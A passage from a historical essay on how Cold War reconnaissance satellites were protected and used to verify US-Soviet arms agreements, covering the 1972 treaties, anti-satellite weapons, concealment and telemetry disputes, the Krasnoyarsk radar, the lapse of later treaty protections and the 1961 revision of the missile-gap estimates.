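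The agencies divided along similar lines over the satellites. The Joint Chiefs wanted the two sides to agree on a statement that current practices were legal. The defence secretary's office wanted the United States to put that view formally on the record. The State Department, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted no formal statement about legality.

Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, described the dispute in *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (NRO, 16 March 1972). He noted speculation that if the United States said nothing, the Soviet Union might one day be able to challenge the satellites or American ground stations abroad.

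The risk was real, but neither alternative would have done much to reduce it. The Joint Chiefs' proposal required the Soviets to endorse a statement they had just insisted on answering. The defence secretary's office had a more practical idea, but a statement by one side does little to constrain the other if the other has disputed it. A later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, faced this problem in 1975, when a senator asked him about Soviet missiles that were larger than an earlier American statement allowed. He said he was "not sure what binding force that has on the Soviets".

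The agencies that preferred silence on whether current monitoring was legal seem to have prevailed. The published statements accompanying the two agreements include American ones on subjects from mobile missiles to submarine docks, but none on that question.

### Why neither side wanted a definition

The negotiators probably had little doubt about what "national technical means" meant. According to an NRO summary of a 1969 policy paper, the American delegation was allowed to say during the talks that national means included "information-gathering satellites", as long as it did not reveal how effective they were. The same paper advised against a confrontation over the satellites.

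A definition in the treaty would have been harder to reconcile with "fact of" secrecy, which Kissinger upheld even after the signing. It might also have become outdated. In October 1969 Captain John Meceda, who reported to the NRO on the preparations for the talks, warned about a rule that would let each side challenge any change in the other's satellites. Under such a rule, the Soviet Union could have challenged the first HEXAGON because it would carry more film capsules than earlier satellites. The CIA was also studying satellites that would return pictures almost immediately, and Moscow could have argued that a 1972 statement protecting "current" practices did not cover them.

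Historians have to infer the Soviet reasons for the vague wording, mostly from American records of the talks. It protected Soviet satellites without requiring Moscow to endorse a practice it had called espionage. It also helped Soviet officials avoid giving away information themselves. In April 1972 the American delegation listed its test ranges for missile defences and named the Soviet one, near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviet delegation replied that the two sides already agreed on what a test range was, and that national means made it possible to identify the existing ones. It apparently preferred relying on American surveillance to naming a secret site in an official statement.

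### NASA's open satellite

Before the talks began, NASA had proposed separating verification from spying. In May 1969 its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent a top-secret paper to the secretaries of state and defence, the director of the CIA and the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. NASA recommended "an open satellite system" used only to check whether the two countries were keeping their agreements. It argued that using the secret reconnaissance satellites for this purpose risked exposing them. With an open system, neither government would have to reveal anything about its existing satellites, and both could say that they were using space for peaceful purposes.

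The open satellites would also have helped if the United States caught the Soviet Union cheating. Perry pointed out that to stop a violation, the United States had to be willing to reveal that it knew, which could expose how it had found out. Under NASA's plan, a secret satellite could have found the violation and an open one could have provided the evidence for a public challenge.

The government did not accept the proposal. If a treaty named certain satellites as the means of verification, the Soviet Union could argue that it was free to interfere with all the others, including the secret ones. The phrase "national technical means" was vague enough to cover the whole fleet. The open satellites would also have needed cameras good enough to convince the public and Congress, and their photographs would have shown the Soviet Union roughly what American cameras could see.

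### What monitoring required

The Interim Agreement depended on HEXAGON, a satellite that the United States had nearly cancelled. The Nixon administration dropped it in the spring of 1969 to save money. Helms objected, and Roland Inlow, one of his CIA officials, wrote a series of papers arguing that the American proposals for the talks assumed the broad photographic coverage HEXAGON would provide. The administration restored HEXAGON and instead cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed spacecraft that was meant to take extremely detailed photographs but was also having technical problems. The Budget Bureau tried to cancel HEXAGON again in November, but by then the talks had begun and the intelligence agencies agreed that they needed it more than ever.

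In October 1969 the NRO estimated what it would cost to monitor several possible agreements. It was planning an average of four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year, but in the worst case it would need six of each. The extra HEXAGONs would cost $96 million and photograph built-up areas twice every six months to search for mobile missile defences. The extra GAMBITs would cost $48 million and keep a closer watch on naval weapons. The NRO might also need one to four more small satellites a year to study the signals of Soviet missile defences, for another $8 million to $28 million. It also had larger signals satellites on the way, but their costs are still classified.

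The government did not launch the extra missions. After the agreements took effect, it launched fewer satellites of both types than it had originally planned, as these figures from The Space Review show.

| Satellite | Planned per year (1969) | Worst case per year (1969) | Launched 1972 | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAGON | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GAMBIT | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

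The Space Review concludes that the satellites were good enough, and improving fast enough, to monitor the agreements with fewer launches. The agreements were also easier to check than the worst case, because they mainly limited large, fixed sites. In April 1972 the NRO gave the committee that chose its targets the results of a computer simulation of missions through 1975, which assumed that the number of launches would not rise. In some circumstances, monitoring the treaties might still have meant giving up some coverage of unrelated targets.

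The NRO, which ran the satellites, was less confident than the negotiators about what the satellites could verify. In January 1971 an NRO officer wrote that Coyle, the office's representative in the American working group on verification, needed to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". The next month Coyle complained that other agencies had been speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could verify. The NRO was partly defending its territory, but it did not use these warnings to ask for more money. When the Joint Chiefs called for better satellites to verify the agreements, the NRO replied that such improvements were "not SALT dependent" and that the intelligence budget limited them, according to its *JCS Paper* (1972).

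The NRO had good reason to be cautious about weapons that could be disguised. The United States feared that the Soviet Union might turn its anti-aircraft missiles into missile defences, which the ABM Treaty forbade outside the permitted sites. The CIA had long believed that converting the most worrying one, the SA-5, would mean replacing virtually all of its components, and a Soviet official at the talks said the same in June 1970. Some Americans were still concerned, and in April 1972 the US delegation listed the kinds of test it would regard as evidence of a conversion. One was firing an anti-aircraft missile at a target that flew like a long-range ballistic missile.

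That August, Allen, now a major general, wrote that the American list implied "a firm obligation" to detect such tests. He thought this would be difficult because the Soviets would hide the programme and photographs probably could not identify it. The Soviets could also turn off the missile's telemetry without giving the United States grounds to protest, since ordinary tests of anti-aircraft missiles often used none.

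The Americans would have wanted to know about such weapons even without a treaty. In October 1972 Coyle predicted that intelligence collection would concentrate on threats to the United States, "whether covered by treaty or not". He pointed out that a treaty might never ban multiple warheads, because a ban was so hard to negotiate and verify, but the United States would have to look for the warheads anyway.

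## Did the protections hold, and do they still?

No public evidence shows that either superpower destroyed or disabled one of the other's satellites after signing the 1972 treaties. The promise not to hide weapons from satellites held less well. Each government covered things the other wanted to see, and the Soviet Union encrypted its missile telemetry and built a huge radar where the ABM Treaty prohibited it. Most of the legal protection has since lapsed because the arms agreements that provided it have ended.

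### The blinded satellite of 1975

On 18 October 1975, an American satellite 22,300 miles above the Indian Ocean detected a flash a thousand times brighter than the launch of a Soviet long-range missile. Its infrared sensors then went blank. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*, some American experts suspected that a Soviet laser had blinded it. The satellite was meant to warn of a nuclear attack, so a deliberate blinding would have been alarming regardless of the treaties' terms.

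Donald Rumsfeld, the new defence secretary, discounted the laser theory in his first meeting with reporters. Soon afterwards the Pentagon blamed fires from broken gas pipelines, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2004). In February 1978 the Carter administration gave the Senate the same explanation and said the fires had not affected American monitoring.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was unconvinced. Its *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) cited a trade magazine's report that weather satellites had found no natural source for the radiation, which was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch or an ordinary fire. But Arms Control Wonk points out that a sensor built to detect a missile's exhaust has to be so sensitive that a big enough gas fire could overwhelm it. Heritage also acknowledged that the radiation had not come from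 any known Soviet test site, which weakens the case for a laser. By 1984 most people who had looked into the episode accepted the pipeline explanation.

American worries about lasers continued, and by early 1978 intelligence analysts believed that a Soviet laser could destroy the sensors of satellites up to 800 kilometres high. The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* describes a telescope that the CIA commissioned to detect lasers fired at satellites from the Soviet test range at Sary Shagan. Engineers tested it in Florida by pointing it at an American HEXAGON satellite lit by an American laser. The CIA then installed the telescope on a mountain in Iran, but lost the site in the Iranian revolution before the telescope was working. When American officials visited the suspect laser at Sary Shagan in 1989, they found it fairly weak, and the American laser programme was more advanced.

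The United States did shine lasers at Soviet satellites. In the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites*, the space analyst John Pike said that two stations in Hawaii did so regularly. An Air Force spokesman replied that the United States had never tried to damage Soviet equipment permanently and that the beams were too weak to be weapons. He accepted that a powerful enough laser could disrupt a satellite if it was aimed at it for long enough. The 1972 treaties did not define interference, so it was unclear whether lighting up a satellite without harming it violated them.

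### New weapons and failed talks

The Soviet Union resumed testing its satellite interceptor in February 1976, after more than four years. By 26 April it had carried out a second test, and in *Soviet Anti-Satellite Capability* (1976), national security adviser Scowcroft told President Ford that the United States needed to re-examine how vulnerable its satellites were. A mid-1970s American study quoted by The Space Review estimated that the interceptor could reach targets up to 2,500 nautical miles high, and much higher ones if launched on a bigger rocket.

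The United States had no equivalent. In July, Scowcroft (1976) reminded Ford in *U. S. Anti-Satellite Capability* that the country had phased out its nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island in 1974 and had put little effort into a non-nuclear replacement. By December, a panel of outside experts saw an "urgent need" for one, according to *U. S. Anti-Satellite Capabilities* (Scowcroft, 1976). They were mainly concerned that the Soviet Union had begun to use satellites to support its forces directly. Some of these satellites tracked ships at sea and could guide long-range missiles to them.

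In January 1977, two days before leaving office, Ford ordered new anti-satellite weapons. The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 345* called for an interceptor that could destroy satellites in low orbit and put six to ten important ones out of action within a week. It also called for electronic means of disabling satellites in higher orbits, which would be reversible and less provocative in a crisis. The United States would admit to having the interceptor but keep the electronic weapon secret, for fear of encouraging the Soviet Union to jam American signals satellites.

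According to the memorandum, the United States would continue to stress non-interference, and the weapon did not contradict this because it was meant mainly for satellites "not covered by the terms of current treaty obligations". Satellites that guided missiles to ships, for example, were not used to verify treaties.

The same reasoning could be used against American satellites. William Harris of RAND made this point in *Breakout -- Part I*, a draft for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He wrote that there was "virtually no legal duty" to leave satellites alone while they collected intelligence for purposes other than checking treaty limits. But the same satellites did both jobs. In the 1973 Middle East war, American satellites located Syrian anti-aircraft missiles, and the information was available within two hours. KENNEN, a satellite that from 1977 sent back pictures almost immediately,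 would be still more useful in a battle. The draft suggests that Moscow would care more about the satellites' help in battle than about their role in verification.

Carter tried to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons while continuing to develop one. The talks opened in Helsinki in June 1978. The Press (1978), a New Zealand newspaper, noted that the existing promise not to interfere with spy satellites did not cover most of the 1,500 military satellites launched by then. The two sides met again in Bern in January 1979 and in Vienna that spring.

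The American and Soviet delegations could not agree on what to ban. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria to the Department of State*, Buchheim (1979), who led the American delegation, reported that his side wanted to prohibit certain acts against objects in space. The Soviet side seemed to want to cover acts against their missions too. Those would have been harder to define, since a government can defeat a satellite's mission without touching the satellite, for instance by jamming its radio link.

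The Soviet draft also had a provision on "hostile acts" that would apparently have let a government act against any satellite it considered hostile. In May the American secretary of state, Vance, told the Soviet ambassador that this wording would "totally undermine the agreement" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*). The wording resembled the Soviet position of 1962, under which a satellite's purpose determined whether it was lawful. Moscow also insisted that an agreement cover the American space shuttle, whose design allowed it to retrieve satellites from orbit. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its published records of the talks, these disputes hampered the negotiations, and Carter's interest in arms control beyond SALT faded after the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

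The Soviet Union last tested its interceptor in June 1982. The next year it announced that it would stop such tests in space if other countries did too. A mutual halt would have preserved a Soviet lead, since the Soviet Union had tested its weapon many times and the United States had not yet tested its new one in space. But it would also have spared the Soviet Union a race it might well have lost. It is unclear which consideration mattered more to Soviet leaders.

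On 13 September 1985 an American fighter aircraft launched an ASM-135 missile (The Black Vault, 2015) that destroyed P78-1, an American scientific satellite. The test did not break the 1972 promise, because the satellite was American. Congress then barred further tests against objects in space, and the Pentagon cancelled the missile in 1988.

### Allegations of jamming

In June 1984, while Congress was debating whether to allow the American tests, two publications reported that the Soviet Union was jamming American satellites that monitored its missile tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) repeated the charge and said unnamed officials had confirmed it. The jamming reportedly coincided with missile launches and started after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983.

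If true, this would have been a clear breach of the promise not to interfere. But the allegation remains unproven. The Heritage Foundation gave no technical evidence for it and was using it to argue for the American weapon. President Reagan's administration was quick to accuse Moscow of breaking arms agreements, but it did not include jamming in the list of seven alleged violations it sent Congress in January 1984, although by the Heritage Foundation's account the jamming had begun months earlier.

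### Covers, nets and the consultative commission

The two governments discussed complaints about the 1972 agreements privately in the Standing Consultative Commission. American intelligence agencies reported anything suspicious to a committee of the National Security Council, and the president decided whether to raise it. The Carter administration's report to the Senate in February 1978 listed the main American complaints and what had become of them. The Heritage Foundation quoted the report at length to dispute it.

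In 1973 the United States noticed about 150 new silos at Soviet missile fields, although the Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers. Soviet officials said the silos were control centres for launching missiles from other silos. The new silos resembled missile silos, with similar doors and suspension equipment. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, after its own intelligence showed the silos were in use as control centres.

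Soviet concealment increased substantially in 1974. Workers covered parts of the submarine yard at Severomorsk, near the Norwegian border, with canvas and planks. The Americans complained that more concealment could eventually prevent verification. Moscow replied that this was an old construction practice and that the treaties allowed it to continue. In early 1975 the Americans concluded that the concealment had stopped spreading. By their account, none of it had prevented them from checking the agreements.

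In early 1977 American analysts saw a large net over a silo at a Soviet missile test range. The United States objected that the net could hide a change in the silo's size, which the Interim Agreement limited. The Soviet Union denied that the agreement applied, but it took the net down.

The Soviet Union had a similar complaint. In 1973 the United States started using much larger shelters to protect work on its Minuteman missile silos from the weather, and Soviet delegates objected that these blocked the view from above. In early 1977 the United States cut the shelters' size by almost half.

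Sometimes the commission dealt with a problem before anyone had to complain. By early 1976 the Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 old launchers to make room for new submarine missiles. Its delegates admitted that work on 41 of them was late. The Soviet Union agreed not to begin sea trials of any more missile submarines until the work was complete, and the administration reported that it kept to this.

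The Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union may have stopped some of these activities only because it already had the information it wanted. That was a fair suspicion about tests of an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, because the Soviet Union had already carried out more than a dozen before it ended them following American complaints. The argument is weaker for the net, because removing it exposed the silo to American satellites again. The commission was good at clearing up questions that both sides wanted settled, but it could not force either side to answer.

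### Encrypted telemetry

Telemetry was harder to protect than photography, because the side testing the missile controlled the signal. The Americans wanted it because it could reveal what photographs could not. The former defence secretary Melvin Laird reported that American analysts had decoded telemetry from the SS-20, a Soviet intermediate-range missile, and concluded that it had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. If fuel replaced the ballast, the missile could reach the United States.

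Encryption did not clearly violate the 1972 agreements. They prohibited concealment only where it impeded verification, and the Interim Agreement did not limit the range of Soviet missiles or how many warheads each could carry. The Carter administration found in its 1978 report that Soviet encryption had not impeded verification of the agreement.

SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, was the first agreement to mention encryption. Its limits on new missiles were difficult to check without telemetry. The treaty allowed each side to encrypt its signals, except when doing so impeded verification, but it did not specify which signals had to stay unencrypted. If the Americans complained that they needed a particular channel, they would reveal to the Soviet Union what they could intercept and how they used it.

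The United States had also just lost the CIA site in Iran where it had put the laser telescope. The site was mainly for intercepting signals from missiles and rockets launched at Baikonur, in Soviet Kazakhstan. According to The Space Review, losing it prompted a major review of how well the United States could monitor a SALT treaty. Supporters of SALT II were still confident in American monitoring. *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, published in Scientific American in early 1979, argued that American technical means could detect any violation large enough to give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage.

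The US Senate never voted on SALT II, though both governments said they would observe it. In January 1984 Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment by encrypting telemetry. The dispute centred on the SS-25. Moscow described it as a modernised version of an older missile, but Washington considered it a second new type, and the treaty allowed only one. The Heritage Foundation claimed that the Soviet Union had encrypted more than 90 per cent of the missile's test data. The United States probably could not have settled the question from photographs alone.

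The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, dealt with the problem much more directly. With limited exceptions, it prohibited encrypting or jamming telemetry from missile tests, and it required each side to give the other recordings of that data. By then the Soviet Union was also accepting inspectors, so neither government had to rely only on what it could intercept.

### What could go wrong with relying on satellites

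US reliance on satellites had rested on three assumptions, according to *Breakout Warning* (Perry, 1977), a Top Secret study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that the government released in 2025. Perry worried mainly about "breakout", in which the Soviet Union would try to gain a decisive advantage by secretly preparing new weapons and then deploying them quickly.

American officials assumed their satellites could provide conclusive evidence of a violation, but Perry thought the evidence was more likely to be ambiguous. Clouds covered an average of 60 per cent of the Soviet Union, and cameras could not see through roofs. Even clear pictures could mislead. American satellites photographed underground grain stores for several years, but nobody identified them correctly until émigrés explained what they were. Analysts also found a growing number of Soviet installations they could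 not identify. In Perry's view, a democracy would struggle to respond to a threat it could not demonstrate, because rearming was expensive and military action needed a clear justification.

The Americans also assumed that the Soviet Union could not hide a build-up long enough or well enough to create a serious threat. That was reasonable for large missiles in fixed silos, which took four to eight years to develop and deploy. Perry was less confident about mobile missiles and cruise missiles, which needed little construction. In his unclassified paper of the same year, he noted that adding 15 or 20 centimetres of fuel tank could double a cruise missile's range. He also pointed out that a country could gain an advantage from a secret programme even if its rival eventually found out, as long as the new weapon was partly deployed by then.

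Finally, American officials assumed that Soviet leaders believed the satellites were this good, and so would not seriously try to cheat. The Soviet belief could protect the agreements even if it slightly exaggerated what the satellites could do. But by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was judging American cameras well. From 1975 its trackers could tell HEXAGON, which photographed wide areas, from GAMBIT, which took sharper pictures. The Soviets left some objects in the open when HEXAGON passed and removed or covered them for GAMBIT. The United States had once fooled them by flying GAMBIT in an orbit normally used by HEXAGON, and it photographed things they had previously hidden.

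Soviet officials may have understood the satellites even earlier. According to Harris, when the United States first launched HEXAGON in 1971, the Soviet system that warned military units of passing satellites immediately had the right details of HEXAGON's mission and the width of the strip it photographed. The National Security Agency thought this showed that the Soviets had known about the satellite beforehand.

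Perry distinguished passive interference, such as camouflage, from active interference with the satellite itself. Open attacks worried him less than subtle ones, since after an open attack the United States would at least know that arms control had failed. If a satellite stopped working for no clear reason, American officials would not know whether to blame the Soviet Union, and they could lose sight of Soviet activity for some time. Newer satellites lasted longer and cost more, so the United States kept few in reserve. In the late 1970s it expected 60 to 90 days a year, in short intervals, with neither HEXAGON nor GAMBIT in orbit.

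Perry also thought that Moscow might one day declare GAMBIT, though not HEXAGON, an instrument of espionage. In his draft, Harris asks at what level of detail observation would become espionage. He notes that the best American pictures could show objects half a foot across and were much sharper than intelligence analysts thought Soviet ones were. But he also cites a 1974 Soviet journal article in which the scholar G. A. Trofimenko wrote that verification by national means was to be done "primarily by satellite". Trofimenko wrote this four years before the United States officially admitted that it photographed the Soviet Union from orbit, and he didn't exclude the sharper satellites.

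Perry accepted that the satellites were adequate for the agreements then in force, as long as nobody interfered with them and concealment did not increase. He thought a breakout might well be unlikely, but he called for a new review of what the United States needed to get warning of one, including whether it needed a backup satellite system for crises. He wrote that if the review found satellites were no longer enough, negotiators would probably have to take up on-site inspection again. No Soviet breakout of the kind he feared ever came to light.

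The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 supported some of his doubts. The anthrax came from a Soviet biological weapons plant that violated the 1972 ban on such weapons, and the United States learned of the outbreak only in 1980. The ban had no system of verification, and satellites could reveal little because most of the work took place inside ordinary-looking buildings.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

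The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, was too large to hide. Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new radars for early warning of missile attack only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar deep inside the country could help to direct missile defences and would be easier to defend. Large radars also took years to build, so the negotiators had restricted them to give each side early notice if the other was preparing a nationwide defence.

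In the summer of 1983 American analysts found such a radar under construction in satellite photographs. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east, away from that border and across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. It looked like radars that the Soviet Union was building elsewhere for early warning. Work had probably been under way for about two years or more, so the discovery was not prompt, but it came long before the radar could operate.

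Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was a clever answer because the 1972 exemption for radars used as national technical means also covered space tracking and included no test of a radar's real purpose. American officials replied that the radar's position and direction made it poor for tracking satellites but well suited to detecting missiles launched by submarines in the North Pacific. Photographs could establish the radar's position and direction, but not what the Soviet Union intended.

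The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualification. It repeatedly raised the matter in the consultative commission, where Soviet delegates kept to their explanation. Some American officials feared the radar was part of a planned missile defence and others thought it mainly filled a gap in Soviet early warning, but either purpose would have broken the treaty.

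In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US House of Representatives visit the site. They photographed it extensively and found it unfinished and rather badly built. They doubted it was meant to direct missile defences, and argued that it was not yet a violation because it was not working. The administration disagreed, since the treaty limited where a country could build such radars, not just where it could operate them. The following month Moscow announced it would suspend construction for a year.

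The United States refused to sign a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered to turn the site into an international centre for space research, which would have let the Soviets avoid admitting anything. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle it. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the ABM Treaty. He said the leadership had needed several years to learn the whole truth.

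Soviet officials later said the military had chosen the site to save money. A lawful radar on the north-eastern edge of the country would have had to be built on permafrost, far from roads and power supplies, and one station might not have been enough. If so, Shevardnadze's account was too kind to the leaders who approved the project, because someone had chosen to accept a violation for the sake of convenience. The explanation also suggests that the radar was for early warning, not the start of a secret nationwide defence.

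Krasnoyarsk bears out much of Perry's analysis. Soviet leaders must have expected the Americans to see the large installation, but they built it anyway. The satellites found it and provided good evidence that it was illegal. Getting Moscow to admit the violation then took six years, a change of leadership and the prospect of another treaty.

### The clause in later treaties

Later agreements repeated the promise not to interfere with national technical means, usually in much the same words. Krepon listed these agreements around 2010, when the US Senate was debating New START. Most of their protections have since ended.

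| Agreement | Signed | What happened to its non-interference clause |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew |
| Interim Agreement | 1972 | Expired in October 1977 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | In force since 1990, renewing every five years |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | 1976 | In force since 1990 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Never entered into force |
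| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1990 | Ended for Russia in November 2023, when it withdrew |
| START | 1991 | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | Never entered into force |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Has not entered into force |
| New START | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

Some of these treaties also required each country to help the other's satellites. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but not the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The United States could therefore ask the Soviet Union, up to six times a year for up to three years, to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles outside. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply and then had to leave the missiles in view for twelve hours.

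New START kept the bans on interference and on concealment that impeded verification. It also required Russia and the United States to exchange telemetry from an equal number of missile launches each year, up to five. But it did not prohibit covers at missile bases, so in 2010 the two countries still allowed themselves some exemption of the kind they had written in 1972.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the treaty's limits on weapon numbers. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid. The treaty allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. The treaty's protection for satellites therefore ended on 5 February 2026.

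### What still protects the satellites

In 2010 Krepon warned that without New START, the ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would depend on an old nuclear testing treaty and two agreements that Russia might leave. The Senate's approval of New START that December delayed the problem. It has since become immediate, and it is worse than he described because the INF and conventional forces treaties are gone.

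The old treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. It renews automatically every five years unless either country gives at least six months' notice. Neither government had announced a withdrawal by the last deadline, in June 2025, so the treaty should run until December 2030. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which covers explosions for purposes such as excavation, depends on it and contains a similar clause.

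The promise therefore survives, but it protects only equipment used to check limits on nuclear explosions. Harris thought in the 1970s that the treaty on peaceful explosions gave satellites extra protection because the same ones monitored both explosions and missiles. The United States could still make the same argument, since a satellite that photographs missile bases can also photograph preparations for a nuclear test. Russia could answer with Harris's other argument, that a satellite has no protection while it is doing something else.

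Two broader agreements also remain in force. The Outer Space Treaty guarantees free use of space and requires a country to consult others before an activity that could cause them harmful interference. A 1971 agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war requires Russia and the United States to notify each other of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. Neither specifically bans interfering with a reconnaissance satellite.

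Both countries have kept developing ways to attack satellites. In February 2008, a year after China destroyed an old weather satellite, the United States used a ship-launched missile to destroy USA-193, one of its own spy satellites, which had malfunctioned (The Black Vault). The American government said it was preventing the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but the shot also showed that a missile-defence interceptor could hit a satellite. Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

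In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out destructive tests of this kind, and many other countries made the same pledge. Russia did not, and it voted against a United Nations resolution calling on countries to make it. The American pledge covers only tests with missiles fired from the earth. It does not prohibit possessing such missiles or jamming satellites. In 2020 the US Space Force announced that a new ground-based jammer for communications satellites was ready for use.

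Other activities have been closer to the old dispute over spying. Early in 2020 American commanders complained that two Russian satellites were following an American reconnaissance satellite. The Russian satellites were probably inspecting it, which does not obviously interfere with it, but a spacecraft that can get close enough to inspect a satellite may also be able to damage it. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that commercial satellites could become "a legitimate target for retaliation" if they were used in the war in Ukraine. The old treaties never settled whether commercial satellites count as part of a government's national technical means when it hires them or buys their pictures.

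In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed, and American officials later made clear it was nuclear. Russia denied the accusation. In April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, saying the text should have covered all weapons in space. A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage Russian satellites as well as American ones, much as the American nuclear test Starfish Prime damaged American satellites in 1962. But Russia has far fewer satellites to lose than the United States, so the wish to protect them restrains Russia less than it restrained the Soviet Union.

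## Did watching each other make the superpowers safer?

Reconnaissance satellites corrected a dangerous American mistake about Soviet strength. The United States was ahead in intercontinental missiles, but in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that might tempt Moscow to attack first. It is much harder to tell whether the satellites also made war less likely, partly because the photographs that reassured Washington also helped it locate targets for its own weapons.

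### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of Soviet missile strength on 1 August 1960, less than three weeks before CORONA's first film came back. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles and could not positively identify any launch site outside the known test ranges. They reasoned instead from Soviet strategy, Soviet factory practice and the number of missiles an attack on American bomber bases would require.

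The US Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were setting aside a good deal of negative evidence, and that this led to "unrealistic over-estimation". But the agencies had seen so little of the Soviet Union that their failure to find missile bases was weak evidence that there were none. Satellites let analysts search large areas and rule them out as missile sites.

The table shows how far the estimates fell. The 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum to the CIA's Robert Amory, and the later ones from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

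| Estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers | For 1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) says the US estimate of Soviet missile launchers fell to 10–25 within one month of the first successful CORONA mission, but the fall took thirteen months. In June 1961 the agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers, and it was 6 September before a memorandum published by the State Department called that figure "probably too high". By the end of that month the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where they most expected to find intercontinental missiles. Many of the suspected sites were empty, and the agencies had found five confirmed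 or possible missile complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected.

Even the new estimate was probably too high. According to *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016), the United States had 63 intercontinental missiles in place when the estimate fell. Two years later, the Soviet force included only four of the first-generation missiles that the 1961 figure was mainly based on. The Soviet Union had decided to build few of them because they were cumbersome, and was waiting for a better design.

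The photographs also confirmed that America's allies were in as much danger as the agencies had thought. The Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe.

### What Washington did with the knowledge

Muszyński-Sulima argues that the photographs ended any serious American interest in preventive war. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to strike while it still can, and the new estimate removed that fear. The argument is reasonable, but most of the evidence for such interest comes from a decade earlier. President Truman's private journals show that he considered a first strike around the time of the Korean War. By 1961 there was less interest in preventive war for the photographs to end.

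Satellite photographs did not stop the American build-up. The United States went from 63 intercontinental missiles in 1961 to more than 800 in 1964, and eventually to 1,054. American planners had some reason to keep building, because intelligence analysts still predicted rapid Soviet growth in their September 1961 estimate and judged that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers. But in 1964 the CIA, using CORONA photographs, put the Soviet force at no more than 197 missiles that could reach the United States. The United States had built about four times as many, while knowing roughly how large the Soviet force was.

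The effect may have been greater later in the decade. By late 1968 the Soviet Union had 896 intercontinental missiles and was building more silos, while the United States was building none. American leaders could see their lead disappearing and did not try to restore it by adding launchers. Instead they developed missiles with several warheads each, and satellites could not count the warheads. Accurate information about launchers may have calmed that part of the arms race, but it didn't end the race.

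### Gaddis and the long peace

The best-known case that the satellites helped prevent war is in *The Long Peace* (1987), by the American historian John Lewis Gaddis. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided war with each other since 1945 partly because of nuclear weapons, the simplicity of a world with only two great powers, and the lack of close economic ties between them. He also gave a large role to what he called the "reconnaissance satellite regime", the custom of letting each other's satellites pass overhead unhindered.

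Satellites let the superpowers assess each other's strength to a degree "totally unprecedented in the history of relations between great powers", according to a passage quoted by E-International Relations. Governments have often gone to war because they misjudged an opponent. If each side can count the other's missiles, it is less likely to believe it can win easily, or to panic about a threat that doesn't exist, such as the supposed missile gap.

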